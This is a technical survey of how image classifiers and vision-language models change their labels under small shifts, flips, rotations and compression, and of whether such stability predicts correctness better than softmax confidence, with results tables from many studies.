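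The classic remedy in signal processing is to blur before discarding positions, so that each remaining position also carries some information about its neighbours. This works if all later steps are weighted sums, but ReLU can undo it. In an example from Azulay and Weiss, a single bright point becomes (0, 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0) after blurring, and keeping every second value leaves (0, 4, 4, 0). If the point starts one pixel further left, the remaining values are (1, 6, 1, 0). Both sets add up to 8, so the shift doesn't change the total. But if the next layer subtracts 5 from each value and applies ReLU, the first total becomes 0 and the second becomes 1.

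Vision transformers have a similar problem at the first step, when they cut the picture into squares, often 16 pixels wide. Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, point out that this is the same as a convolution that keeps only every sixteenth position. If the picture moves one pixel to the right, every square loses a column of pixels on one side and gains one on the other. If it moves 16 pixels, the contents of the squares stay intact, but each square gets a different position code, a list of numbers that marks its place in the picture.

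Michaeli and Soudry removed most of this sensitivity to shifts from a transformer called XCiT. They blurred before each downsampling step, dropped the position codes and replaced several other operations. The original model gave the same label after a random shift for 91.4% of ImageNet's validation pictures, and the new version did so for 99.5%. In these tests, pixels shifted off one side reappeared on the other. Accuracy barely changed, from 82.0% to 81.8%, but training time rose from 69 hours to 487.

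### What networks learn from flipped and cropped training pictures

Builders more often rely on augmentation. During training, the program shows the network random crops of each picture and flips about half of them, without changing the label. The network gets a penalty whenever it mislabels one of these versions, so it learns to give similar outputs for all of them.

But the penalty applies only to training pictures, so Azulay and Weiss argue that networks learn to ignore shifts only in pictures similar to those. To test this, they measured how close each test picture's feature vector was to those of its ten nearest training pictures, then moved the picture by one pixel. The label almost never changed for the pictures most similar to the training set, but it changed nearly 30% of the time for the least similar ones, although the networks had seen random crops throughout training.

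Training with random flips has a similar limit. *Encoding Involutory Invariances in Neural Networks* (2021) describes a small experiment that used 165 photographs of 15 people and trained a convolutional network with random flips. Flipping a photograph still changed the predicted person for more than 10% of the photographs, even among those used in training. Flipping changed none of the predictions of a network whose first layer had mirror-symmetric kernels. An earlier paper, *Mirror, mirror on the wall, tell me, is the error small?* (2015), reports that methods for locating objects and their parts also gave inconsistent results on mirrored pictures, despite training on them.

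### Measurements on mirrored photographs

The largest of these tests of mirroring measured confidence scores, not labels. In *KS(conf)*, Sun and Lampert (2018) wanted to warn operators when the pictures reaching a classifier have changed, for example because someone mounted a camera upside down. Their method compares the confidence scores of a new batch with those of ordinary pictures. For every confidence level, it calculates what share of each group scores at or below that level, and takes the largest gap between the two shares. For a batch of 1,000 pictures and a false alarm rate of 1%, it raises an alarm when the gap exceeds 5.1 percentage points.

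Sun and Lampert altered 100,000 ImageNet test pictures in various ways and ran them through five convolutional networks. Horizontal flips had no noticeable effect on any network's distribution of confidence scores, probably because the networks had trained on flipped pictures. Vertical flips and rotations by 90, 180 and 270 degrees clearly changed the distribution. The network VGG19 correctly labelled one photograph "ski", but labelled it "shovel" when it was upside down.

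The distribution of scores can stay the same even when individual scores change. If four pictures have confidences of 90%, 80%, 60% and 40%, and a flip changes these to 40%, 60%, 80% and 90%, every score is different but the distribution is the same. The labels can also change without affecting the distribution, because the method uses only the largest softmax value, not the class it belongs to. A changed distribution is more informative because it means that at least some scores have changed.

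Henderson and Izquierdo gave four photographs and their mirror images to a scene classifier. The top label stayed the same in all four pairs, and the largest change in a top score was from 72% to 66%, for "skyscraper". They then tried a general object classifier on four photographs at two sizes each. Mirroring changed the label in three of the eight cases, for example from "oil refinery" to "industrial park" for the London skyline.

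The label also changed with the size of the picture. The classifier labelled the larger picture of the Palace of Westminster "fire truck" and the smaller one "building", and each picture's mirror image got the same label as the original. Eight comparisons on one website can't establish how often flipping changes a label, but they show that a wrong label can stay the same when the image is flipped.

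### Measurements on shifted and compressed photographs

There are much better counts of how often shifts change individual labels. Azulay and Weiss tested 1,000 ImageNet pictures in several ways. When they moved a normal crop by one pixel diagonally, the top label of a ResNet-50 changed for 6% of the pictures. When they shrank the whole picture to about 100 pixels, placed it on a black background and moved it by one pixel, the top label changed for 20%. For a second ResNet-50, from a different software package, the figures were 14% and 29%, so networks with the same design can differ by about a factor of two.

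Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, repeated the crop test on newer networks, again with 1,000 pictures. They tried random shifts and also searched for the shift most likely to change the label. OpenCLIP is an openly available version of CLIP that learned from about two billion captioned pictures. The table shows how many pictures kept their label:

| Network | Up to 1 pixel, random | Up to 1 pixel, worst | Up to 9 pixels, random | Up to 9 pixels, worst |
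|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 94.5% | 86.5% | 91.6% | 69.8% |
| ConvNeXt (large) | 97.9% | 94.4% | 96.3% | 85.7% |
| OpenCLIP | 94.4% | 85.4% | 90.5% | 65.3% |
| DINOv2 | 97.6% | 93.5% | 95.9% | 84.2% |

ConvNeXt and DINOv2 were more stable than ResNet-50, but OpenCLIP was not, despite its very large training set. The random column shows how often a single crop changes the label. The rates in the worst-case column are much higher because they count a picture if any small shift changes its label.

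The feature vectors changed more than the labels did. Shifman and Weiss used each picture's feature vector to find the most similar picture among 1,300 from the same class. With DINOv2, a random one-pixel shift changed the match about 15% of the time, and the worst one-pixel shift changed it 38% of the time. A clear photograph can keep its label despite such changes because its top logit is far above the others.

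They also found a way to stabilise an existing network without retraining it. The program uses a fixed formula to score every possible crop and passes only the highest-scoring one to the network. After a small shift, the same crop usually still scores highest, so the network receives exactly the same pixels. With this method, DINOv2 kept its label under the worst one-pixel shift for 98.8% of the pictures, though its accuracy fell from 84.1% to 82.4%. The formula only needs to choose crops consistently, so even one with random weights worked.

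Compression and other everyday edits also move feature vectors. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six versions of CLIP and DINOv2 on pictures altered by nine kinds of edit, including JPEG compression, brightness changes and blur. For each picture and kind of edit, they varied the strength and measured the radius of the smallest ball that contained all the resulting feature vectors. A radius of 0 means the edit had no effect. The vectors often spread widely, and vision transformers were more stable than ResNets of similar size. Average accuracy fell roughly in a straight line as the radius grew. In the worst example they highlight, a blur that imitates frosted glass lowered a classifier's ImageNet accuracy by 9.4%.

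### Measurements on rotated photographs

Rotations do more damage than small shifts, partly because ordinary augmentation doesn't include them. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, rotated pictures by up to 30 degrees and also moved them by up to about a tenth of their width. For each picture, they tried one random combination and then searched a grid of 775 combinations for one that produced a wrong label. These are the shares of pictures that the networks labelled correctly:

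| Training | Unchanged | Random change | Worst change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ordinary | 76.0% | 63.4% | 31.4% |
| ImageNet, with random rotations and shifts | 66.0% | 68.6% | 32.9% |
| ImageNet, with the worst of ten changes | 76.1% | 73.2% | 52.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 92.6% | 60.9% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, with random rotations and shifts | 90.0% | 90.9% | 58.9% |

Training with random rotations and shifts worked well on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, it made the network better at labelling altered pictures than unaltered ones and hardly helped against the worst change. Training on the worst of ten random changes each time was much more effective.

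The table gives accuracy, so it understates how often labels change. A picture that goes from one wrong label to another counts as wrong both times. Engstrom and colleagues also found that the angles that cause errors don't form a single range. A network may label a picture correctly at 10 degrees, wrongly at 12 and correctly again at 15, so we can't infer much about the angles in between from trying one or two.

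### When the top three labels change places

A label can change even if the network's output has barely moved. Suppose the kaleidoscope pattern gets nearly equal logits for "quilt", "velvet" and "maze", and logits of 0 for the other 997 classes. A slightly different crop then changes the three logits a little:

| Label | Logit before | Softmax before | Logit after | Softmax after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
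| quilt | 6.06 | 19.1% | 6.00 | 18.0% |
| velvet | 6.03 | 18.5% | 6.05 | 18.9% |
| maze | 6.00 | 18.0% | 6.04 | 18.7% |

No logit has moved by more than 0.06, but all three labels have changed rank. "Quilt" has dropped from first to third, and "velvet" is now the top label. The confidence has only gone from 19.1% to 18.9%. Someone who saw only the two top labels might think the network had detected something quite different in the second crop.

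The confidence can also change a lot while the label stays the same. If a crop lowers the top logit from 10 to 8 while the other 999 stay at 0, the confidence drops from 96% to 75%, but the top logit still leads by 8. The label can't change unless some logit moves by at least half the margin, which is the gap between the top two logits before the crop.

To check whether the label changes were only near-ties of this kind, Azulay and Weiss also measured how much the softmax value of the original top label changed. In the black background test, where 20% of the labels changed, this value moved by an average of 8.6 percentage points. If near-ties had caused all the label changes and the other pictures had been stable, the average would have been close to zero. Labels changed less often when confidence was high, but similarity to the training pictures was a better predictor of whether a label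 would change.

### Patterns and drawings

Nearly all these measurements use photographs of listed objects. There seem to be no good counts of how often abstract patterns change labels after a flip, a turn or a small shift. Azulay and Weiss's results suggest that abstract patterns, being unlike the training pictures, would be less stable than typical photographs. But the unusual pictures in their experiment were still photographs, such as a dog seen from far away among other objects.

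The closest test on abstract shapes had models compare pictures rather than label them. In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) showed pairs of pictures to models that take both images and text, and asked whether rotating the first could give the second. When the answer was yes, GPT-5.2 was correct for 99% of photographs, 85% of sketches and 70% of handwritten characters from 50 scripts. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 85%, 73% and 55%. The characters were rotated by 10 to 90 degrees, but the photographs and sketches by 90, 180 or 270 degrees, so the drop from sketches to characters may partly reflect the different angles.

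Qiu and colleagues also compared the feature vectors of characters before and after rotation in four networks, including CLIP, DINOv2 and SigLIP. In all four, the vectors became less similar at larger angles, and DINOv2's changed the most. Rotation therefore affects these networks' features when a picture has little besides shape, but the comparison doesn't measure how often a label would change.

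Repeating patterns may be especially sensitive to downsampling. Suppose a feature responds to a small motif only at even positions, and a pattern contains ten copies of the motif, spaced eight pixels apart. Either all ten copies are at even positions or none are, so a one-pixel shift can change the number of responses from ten to zero. In a photograph with ten copies at irregular positions, about five would be at even positions both before and after the shift, so the average response would hardly change. Real features respond less sharply than this, and the effect depends on the spacing. Copies seven pixels apart alternate between even and odd positions, so there are five responses both before and after a one-pixel shift.

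## Whether a stable answer is more likely to be right

People repeat a classification on an altered copy of the image because they expect a wrong label to change more readily than a right one. A strawberry is still a strawberry when the camera moves slightly, so a network that has recognised it should return the same label. If the label came from an accidental detail, a small change might remove that detail and change the label.

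On average, stable answers are right more often than unstable ones. But confidence also separates right answers from wrong ones fairly well, and the classifier produces it with the original answer, without extra computation. Checking stability is therefore worthwhile only if it provides information that confidence doesn't.

### An early test with five small changes

Bahat and Shakhnarovich (2018), in *Confidence from Invariance to Image Transformations*, altered each picture in five ways: mirroring it, blurring it horizontally, turning it grey, raising its contrast and adjusting its brightness with a gamma correction. In one of their examples, a network labels two pictures with the same confidence, but one label is wrong. The softmax values for the mislabelled picture change much more across the altered copies.

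They first measured how far the softmax values for a single altered copy diverged from those for the original, and treated a large divergence as a sign of a mistake. On STL-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the divergence after a flip separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as confidence alone, with an AUROC of 0.809 against 0.807. The other four changes did worse, with AUROCs between 0.708 and 0.798.

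Bahat and Shakhnarovich then trained a second, small network to predict mistakes from the classifier's logits. Its AUROC was 0.813 with only the original picture's logits and 0.846 when they added those of the five copies. On ImageNet, adding the copies raised the AUROC only from 0.866 to 0.875. The method also helped with unfamiliar subjects. When they left two of the ten STL-10 classes out of training, it detected pictures of those classes and mistakes on the other eight with an AUROC of 0.762, compared with 0.715 using confidence.

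These gains don't show that stability itself was informative. The second network received the logits of every copy, so it could have learned to average them instead of measuring how much they agreed.

### When a label can change

Kalita and Singh (2026) separate these possibilities in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, starting with an inequality that links stability to the margin.

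Suppose class a has the highest logit for the original picture, and class b has the highest logit after a small change. Let d_a and d_b be the amounts by which the change moves these two logits. Since b has at least caught up with a,

z_b + d_b ≥ z_a + d_a, and therefore z_a − z_b ≤ d_b − d_a

The margin is the lead of a over its closest rival, so it can't be larger than the lead of a over b. This gives

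margin ≤ d_b − d_a ≤ |d_a| + |d_b|

For any two numbers p and q, (p + q)² is at most 2(p² + q²), because the difference between the two is (p − q)². The sum |d_a| + |d_b| is therefore at most √2 times the square root of d_a² + d_b². The length of the whole change in the logits is the square root of the sum of squares over all classes, which can only be larger. So if the label changes,

margin ≤ √2 × (length of the change in the logits)

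This holds for every classifier and every kind of change. Suppose the margin is 4. If the logits move by a length of 2, the margin can shrink by at most 2.83, so the label can't change. If they move by a length of 3, the margin can shrink by up to 4.24, so the label can change, but only if most of the movement is a fall in the top logit and a similar rise in a rival's.

*Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) applies the simpler condition to text classifiers: for a label to change, some logit must move by at least half the margin. All 375 label changes in one of its tests met this condition. Since the condition follows from arithmetic, this result checks that the software works correctly but doesn't test the theory.

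### Why stability mostly repeats the margin

Suppose six small changes reduce the top label's lead over the runner-up by 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3, whatever the picture. Then the margin alone determines how many of the changes the label survives:

| Margin | Changes survived |
|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1 of 6 |
| 2.25 | 4 of 6 |
| 5 | 6 of 6 |
| 10 | 6 of 6 |

Here, ranking the pictures by stability gives the same order as ranking them by margin, except that the last two tie. Stability would add information if the changes shifted the margins of right and wrong answers by different amounts, even when those margins started out equal. For example, if the changes reduced the margins of wrong answers by twice as much, a wrong answer with a margin of 2.25 would stay the same under only two of the six changes, compared with four for a right answer with that margin.

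Kalita and Singh prove a general version of this. Suppose that, given the original logits, the way the logits move doesn't depend on whether the answer is right. Then no score that also uses stability can beat the best score computed from the original logits alone.

Right and wrong answers with similar margins moved by almost the same amount when pictures were sorted into ten groups by margin and compared within each group. The length of the change in the logits separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.515, where 0.5 is chance. The share of changes that left the label the same separated them with an AUROC of 0.535.

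Other scores can be redundant in the same way. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) scored pictures by comparing part of each picture's feature vector with those of training pictures. Restricting the comparison to training pictures of the predicted class raised the AUROC by 5.6 points when they used the score alone, but by only about 0.2 points when they combined it with confidence.

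### Stability against confidence in 201 evaluations

Kalita and Singh compared stability with confidence in 201 evaluations, each on 1,000 pictures. The pictures came from CIFAR-10, STL-10, OCTMNIST (retinal scans) and a collection of outdoor scenes. They tested stability under six changes: a two-degree rotation, 10% more brightness, 10% more contrast, faint noise, a slight blur and JPEG compression.

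Label stability is the share of the six changes that leave the top label the same. Confidence deviation is the average amount by which the top softmax value moves. The consistency score gives equal weight to both:

consistency score = 0.5 × (label stability) + 0.5 × (1 − confidence deviation)

If the top label stays the same after five of the six changes and the confidence moves by 6 percentage points on average, the score is 0.5 × 0.833 + 0.5 × 0.94, or about 0.89. The deviation doesn't depend on which label is on top, so a picture that goes from 60% "quilt" to 60% "velvet" has a deviation of zero. Kalita and Singh tried three other definitions and different weights, but none brought the score close to plain confidence.

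The table shows the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones. The frozen networks kept the features they had learned from ImageNet, and only their final layer was new. The mixed group contains 13 such networks of various designs, all tested on CIFAR-10.

| Networks | Confidence | Margin | Consistency score | Label stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen convolutional networks | 0.876 | 0.874 | 0.819 | 0.700 |
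| Frozen vision transformers | 0.891 | 0.895 | 0.855 | 0.707 |
| Networks trained fully on CIFAR-10 | 0.920 | 0.921 | 0.904 | 0.781 |
| Mixed group | 0.865 | 0.870 | 0.778 | 0.704 |

Label stability is well above 0.5 in every row, so a stable answer is more likely to be right. But confidence does better in every row and needs one run of the network instead of seven. Computing the consistency score took 8 to 15 times as long. The result was similar for small ensembles, which are groups of five final layers that share the same features.

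A second check would be most useful for confident answers, since people tend to accept those. Among answers with at least 90% confidence, label stability had an AUROC of 0.508, which is no better than guessing. Mild changes probably leave nearly all confident labels in place, whether right or wrong. The consistency score reached 0.692 and the margin 0.773. Each run had only about 15 mistakes among some 600 confident answers, so a single run shows little, but these figures are averages over many runs.

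The margin can also be used to certify a label as stable without altering the new picture. Kalita and Singh used conformal prediction for this, but with unlabelled calibration pictures. Suppose there are 99. For each one, the program finds the length of the largest change that any of the six alterations causes in the logits, and multiplies it by √2. The cutoff is the 95th smallest result. If a new picture from the same source has a margin above the cutoff, the program certifies its label as stable. The chance that a new picture is certified and one of the six alterations still changes its label is at most 5%.

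At this level, the method certified 23% of pictures, and the guarantee held in all 84 runs. The certified answers were right 98.9% of the time, compared with 82.6% for the others. The share certified ranged from 1.2% for frozen convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 to 63.5% for transformers on STL-10.

Stability may still be useful when a program doesn't reveal its confidence. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) tested whether models changed their answers to questions about pictures when the pictures were slightly shifted, cropped or rotated, or the questions were reworded. Stable answers were right far more often than unstable ones. The stability of small, openly available models also helped predict whether much larger commercial models would be right. Kalita and Singh likewise found that stability is informative when it is the only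 score available.

### Stable wrong answers

On the retinal scans, a frozen ResNet-18 was right only 62.9% of the time, but its labels stayed the same after 91.3% of the changes to the images. One of the six changes, a two-degree rotation, tested nothing because the images were so small that every pixel stayed where it was.

The gap between consistency and accuracy is partly explained by how common each diagnosis was in training. Drusen, deposits under the retina, made up 8% of the training scans but a quarter of the test scans. The network recognised only 12% of the drusen scans, and its wrong answers for them were as stable as its other answers. Adjusting the logits for the true frequencies closed about 40% of the gap across the networks tested on these scans.

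Kalita and Singh then deliberately produced the same problem on CIFAR-10 by removing 98% of the training pictures of birds and cats. A frozen ResNet-18 trained on the rest labelled 9% of the test pictures of birds and cats correctly, but its labels for them stayed the same under 82% of the changes. A network biased towards common classes will have the same bias when it labels the altered copies.

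Stability can look more useful when networks are compared with each other. *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization* (2022) reports that networks whose outputs change less when a picture is altered also tend to be more accurate. When the alteration was conversion to greyscale, the correlation was above 0.83 on three test sets. This may help in choosing a network, but it doesn't show which of that network's answers are right.

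### Noisy pictures

Stability did add information when the pictures were noisy. Kalita and Singh tested the 14 networks trained fully on CIFAR-10 on pictures with 19 kinds of corruption. The consistency score's AUROC was 0.05 to 0.11 higher than the margin's for the four kinds of noise, but about 0.04 lower for blurred pictures. Over all 19 kinds, the consistency score's AUROC was 0.828, compared with 0.835 for confidence.

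Noise made the networks overconfident, with average confidence 38 percentage points above accuracy. Blurring a noisy picture removes some of the noise, so a label that changes after blurring probably depended on the noise. A score based only on the blurred copy reached 0.878 on noisy pictures, compared with 0.753 for the margin. Blurring changed the logits of right and wrong answers differently even when their original logits were similar, which is the condition under which stability can help.

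To use this in practice, a builder has to know which kind of corruption to expect. Kalita and Singh trained a simple model to predict mistakes from confidence and the margin, with or without the stability scores. The table shows how much the stability scores improved its AUROC on noisy pictures:

| Labelled pictures used to train the model | Gain on noise |
|---|---|
| The same kind of noise | 0.13 |
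| Other corruptions, including other kinds of noise | 0.067 |
| Ordinary pictures only | 0.009 |
| Other corruptions, but no noise | 0.002 |

When they instead held out blur, adding the stability scores lowered the AUROC by 0.046, so the gain didn't carry over to kinds of corruption missing from training. Consistency helped detect pictures that someone had altered to mislead the network, unless the attacker also aimed for stable labels.

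### Stability as a sign of an unfamiliar picture

An unfamiliar picture might get an unstable label even if its confidence is high, so stability could help a program decide which pictures to reject. Kalita and Singh tested this with the same 14 networks, using house numbers from SVHN and photographs from CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar pictures:

| Score | House numbers (SVHN) | CIFAR-100 photographs |
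|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.890 | 0.853 |
| Consistency score, all six changes | 0.841 | 0.844 |
| Consistency score, noise only | 0.910 | 0.846 |
| Label stability | 0.684 | 0.725 |

Confidence beat the full consistency score on both collections. Kalita and Singh had predicted this for CIFAR-100 before the test. They had not predicted that a consistency score computed from the noisy copy alone would beat confidence on house numbers, which it did in 39 of 42 runs. That score did not have this advantage on CIFAR-100, so the advantage may be specific to house numbers.

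Gursoy and Mansard (2026), in *TriScore*, report a similar ordering for networks trained on ImageNet. They compared each picture with its mirror image and a slightly closer crop. On average across four networks and several collections of unfamiliar pictures, including the Textures photographs, counting label changes gave an AUROC of 0.633, and comparing the full sets of softmax values gave 0.787. Without any altered copies, the energy score reached 0.818, and the lead of the top logit over the average of the next four reached 0.840.

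Counting label changes discards a lot of information. With two altered copies, a picture can have only zero, one or two changes, so many familiar and unfamiliar pictures tie. The full softmax values also show when the top score falls, say from 90% to 60%, without changing the label.

### Averaging the copies

Test-time averaging also uses these altered copies. It averages the softmax values over all the copies and uses the result in place of the original output. Suppose a network labels four copies of one picture "strawberry" with confidences of 90%, 60%, 55% and 65%, and four copies of another with 90%, 88%, 91% and 89%. Both labels are stable, but the average confidence is 67.5% for the first picture and 89.5% for the second.

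In Kalita and Singh's tests on networks trained fully on CIFAR-10, average confidence over flipped and slightly shifted copies separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.939, compared with 0.920 for ordinary confidence. No other score based on altered copies beat ordinary confidence on uncorrupted pictures. In the mixed group, average and ordinary confidence tied at 0.865, while counting how often the copies' labels agreed reached 0.742. Averaging can reduce the accidental effects of a particular crop on confidence, while counting agreement uses only whether the top label stayed the same.

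*Classification Confidence Estimation with Test-Time Data-Augmentation* (Bahat and Shakhnarovich, 2020), a major revision of their earlier work, also switches to averaging. It drops the second network and averages the softmax value of the original label over the copies. On every collection they tested, this average ranked right answers above wrong ones better than ordinary confidence did. The gain was small on ImageNet and large on house numbers. When at most 1% of accepted answers could be wrong, averaging raised the share of house numbers a program could accept from 17% to 56%. With a strong ImageNet network, the share rose by only 1.7 percentage points.

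The copies have to suit the subject. Mirrored digits are usually not digits, and confidence on a mirrored house number was a much worse guide than confidence on the original. Bahat and Shakhnarovich therefore left flips out for the house-number collection. Flips also helped less when the network had trained on flipped pictures, probably because it already gave similar outputs for a picture and its mirror image.

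Averaging can change the label as well as the confidence. In *Better Aggregation in Test-Time Augmentation*, Shanmugam, Blalock and colleagues (2020) averaged each network's predictions over 30 flipped, cropped and enlarged copies of each ImageNet picture. Accuracy rose for all four networks they tested, but a little over a third of the labels that averaging changed on a ResNet-18 were wrong. Crops favour small or off-centre objects, so averaging changed one picture's label from "palace" to "dome". Both may be visible, so whether the change counts as a mistake depends on which one the annotators recorded.

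Averaging can also greatly reduce accuracy if the network handles the copies badly. Medeiros (2026), in *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better*, tested it on medical pictures only 28 pixels wide, with networks that had trained on unaltered pictures. Accuracy fell in 11 of 12 combinations of network and collection. The largest drop was for a ResNet-18 on tissue samples, whose accuracy fell from 87.0% to 55.4% with 50 copies.

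Even when averaging works well, it can only choose among the labels on the list. The table compares a photograph of a strawberry with the kaleidoscope pattern:

| Picture | Label | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strawberry | strawberry | 45% | 70% | 65% | 60% |
| | apple | 50% | 20% | 30% | 33% |
| Kaleidoscope pattern | quilt | 70% | 60% | 80% | 70% |
| | velvet | 20% | 30% | 10% | 20% |

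The network mislabels the first copy of the strawberry, but the other two copies outweigh it in the average. Averaging works here because the right label is on the list and most copies contain good evidence for it. For the pattern, averaging gives a steadier estimate of how the network responds to that kind of picture, but a steady 70% doesn't make "quilt" any more correct.

Averaging can still help a program reject a pattern if the copies get different labels. If three crops get 90% for "quilt", "velvet" and "maze" respectively, and each crop gives 5% to each of the other two labels, each label averages 33%, which may fall below the program's threshold. But if all three crops get 90% for "quilt", the average is 90%. When a flipped copy is identical to the original, including it in the average can't lower the score.

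## Forced choice in vision-language models

Vision-language models take both images and text, so they don't need a fixed label set. The user can type in labels, such as "a kaleidoscope pattern", or ask "What is this?" and get a sentence back. The model could also answer that nothing on the list fits. In tests, though, these models usually give a single answer even when an image supports several or none, and the wording of the list sometimes affects the answer more than the image does.

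### A label set made of phrases

CLIP consists of two networks. One turns an image into a vector, and the other turns a piece of text into a vector of the same length. Training on captioned pictures made the vector for each picture point in a similar direction to the vector for its own caption. To build a classifier, the user writes one phrase per class, and the program computes

logit for phrase k = 100 × cos(angle between the image vector and the vector for phrase k)

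The 100 is a multiplier that CLIP learned in training. The program then applies softmax to the logits of the supplied phrases. The phrase vectors take the place of the class weights in an ordinary classifier, so changing the phrases replaces the final layer without retraining.

Suppose the kaleidoscope pattern has a cosine of 0.24 with "a quilt", 0.23 with "a stained-glass window" and 0.20 with "a maze". The table shows what happens if the user adds a phrase with a cosine of 0.29, or rewords the first phrase so that its cosine drops to 0.22:

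| List | Quilt | Window | Maze | Kaleidoscope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original three phrases | 72.1% | 26.5% | 1.3% | not listed |
| With "a kaleidoscope pattern" added | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.01% | 99.1% |
| With "a patchwork quilt" in place of "a quilt" | 25.9% | 70.5% | 3.5% | not listed |

The image is the same in all three rows. Adding a phrase lowers the probability of every other phrase but doesn't change the ratios between them, so "quilt" is still 2.7 times as probable as "window" in the second row. Rewording a phrase changes the ratio of its probability to each of the others, and here a change of 0.02 in one cosine similarity is enough to change the top label.

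Here too, softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so cosines of 0.14, 0.13 and 0.10 would give the same percentages as the first row. Adding "none of the above" as an option does not fix this, because CLIP compares that phrase with the image like any other and has no rule for choosing it when the other phrases match poorly.

### A list in the prompt

Generative vision-language models such as GPT-4o and LLaVA produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. They apply softmax to their whole vocabulary of tokens, not only the user's labels. Listing the labels in the prompt makes them more probable, but the model can usually still produce any other word.

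Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, measured how often this happens. They relabelled 31,250 ImageNet validation pictures and found no listed object in 1,345 of them. They then gave four generative models all 1,000 class names and asked for the one that best described the main object. These are the shares of answers that weren't on the list:

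| Model | All pictures | Pictures with no listed object |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 | 0.9% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4o | 5.3% | 16.4% |
| Qwen3-VL | 10.5% | 24.2% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 26.8% | 42.5% |

All four models gave unlisted answers more often when no listed label fitted the picture, but they still chose a listed label for 57% to 98% of those pictures. An unlisted answer is also an unreliable sign that no label fits, because most pictures do show a listed object. By these figures, only about 13% of GPT-4o's unlisted answers were for pictures with no listed object.

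Researchers often count unlisted answers as mistakes. Kisel and colleagues instead replaced each one with the class name whose text vector was closest to the answer's. This raised LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy on the original labels from 43.4% to 52.7%, and GPT-4o's from 75.4% to 76.4%. The replacement also brings back the forced choice, since even "kaleidoscope pattern" would become one of the 1,000 labels. Their scoring on the new labels counts any answer as correct when a picture has no listed object, so declining to choose a label doesn't improve a model's score.

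Without the list in the prompt, the models named the object freely, and the program matched their answers to the class names afterwards. This raised LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy by nine points, to 62.0%, and lowered GPT-4o's by more than five points, to 70.9%.

Easy alternatives can make a model look much better than it is. On a sample of 625 pictures, GPT-4o chose the original ImageNet label 99.6% of the time when the alternatives were three random classes. The rate fell to 90.7% when the alternatives were classes that another classifier often confused with the right one, and to 74.7% when they were all 999 other classes. The sample included 88 pictures for which the annotators had rejected the original label. With random alternatives, GPT-4o must have chosen the rejected label for nearly all of these too, presumably because the three random classes fitted even worse.

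### Faces in wood grain and in plain patches

People often see a face in an electrical outlet or in wood grain, an effect called pareidolia. *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing* (Chen, Soydaner and Saunders, 2026) used 4,536 photographs of such illusory faces to test whether a model's label depends on what is in the image. Annotators had classified nearly all of the faces as human, animal, cartoon, alien or other, and had judged 3,408 of them to be something other than human.

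Six models had to sort the face-like regions into the same five categories. LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM generated the answer as text. Two versions of CLIP picked the phrase that best matched the region. The sixth, a vision transformer that used no text, picked the category whose average feature vector was most similar to the region's. The main wording described four of the categories as kinds of face, such as "a human face", and "other" as "none of the above".

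LLaVA-1.5 labelled 56% of the non-human faces "human", Qwen2-VL 51% and the larger CLIP 45%. These figures alone might suggest that all three detected a face and took it for a person's. To check, Chen and colleagues chose 400 of the regions and made three controls for each: a crop of the background from the same photograph, the region cut into 64 tiles and shuffled, and a plain patch of the region's average colour. The table shows how often each model answered "human":

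| Model | Face-like region | Background | Shuffled tiles | Plain patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 59% | 12% | 25% | 0% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 51% | 52% | 59% | 100% |
| SmolVLM | 5% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0% |
| CLIP, smaller | 19% | 28% | 86% | 31% |
| CLIP, larger | 44% | 50% | 87% | 87% |
| Vision transformer | 5% | 9% | 8% | 0.5% |

LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL gave similar answers for the face-like regions, but only LLaVA-1.5's answers depended on the face. Qwen2-VL answered "human" as often for the background as for the face-like regions, and always for a plain patch. It also answered "human" when the prompt contained no image, even if "human" came last in the list of categories. When Chen and colleagues asked it to describe 20 of the plain patches, it described a person in every one. That prompt had no category list, so the list can't be the only cause.

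The smaller CLIP labelled 86% of shuffled regions "human", compared with 71% of photographs of real faces. Shuffling leaves fragments such as eye-like circles, which may match "a human face" a little better than they match the other phrases. Tile edges can't explain the result, because blurred regions had none and got the label about as often.

We can't be sure that "human" is the wrong answer for a face in wood grain, because the prompt asks what kind of face it is and the annotators' categories overlap. The plain patches are better evidence because they contain no face, and "other" was one of the options.

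### Changing the words and keeping the images

Chen and colleagues then repeated the test with two other wordings. One gave only the five category names. The other mentioned that the crop might contain a face-like pattern, and widened "human" to include human-like patterns. Each cell shows the share of "human" answers for face-like regions, followed by the share for plain patches:

| Model | Names only | Described as kinds of face | With the face hint |
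|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 11%, 12% | 59%, 0% | 96%, 100% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 9%, 0% | 51%, 100% | 80%, 100% |
| SmolVLM | 4%, 0% | 5%, 0% | 6%, 0% |
| CLIP, smaller | 22%, 43% | 19%, 31% | 8%, 4% |
| CLIP, larger | 59%, 88% | 44%, 87% | 16%, 28% |

LLaVA-1.5 distinguished the faces from the plain patches under only one of the three wordings. A wider category could explain why more face-like regions got the label, but not why every plain patch did. SmolVLM's answers barely changed between wordings. It was able to use the "human" label, since it gave that label to at least 93% of real faces under every wording.

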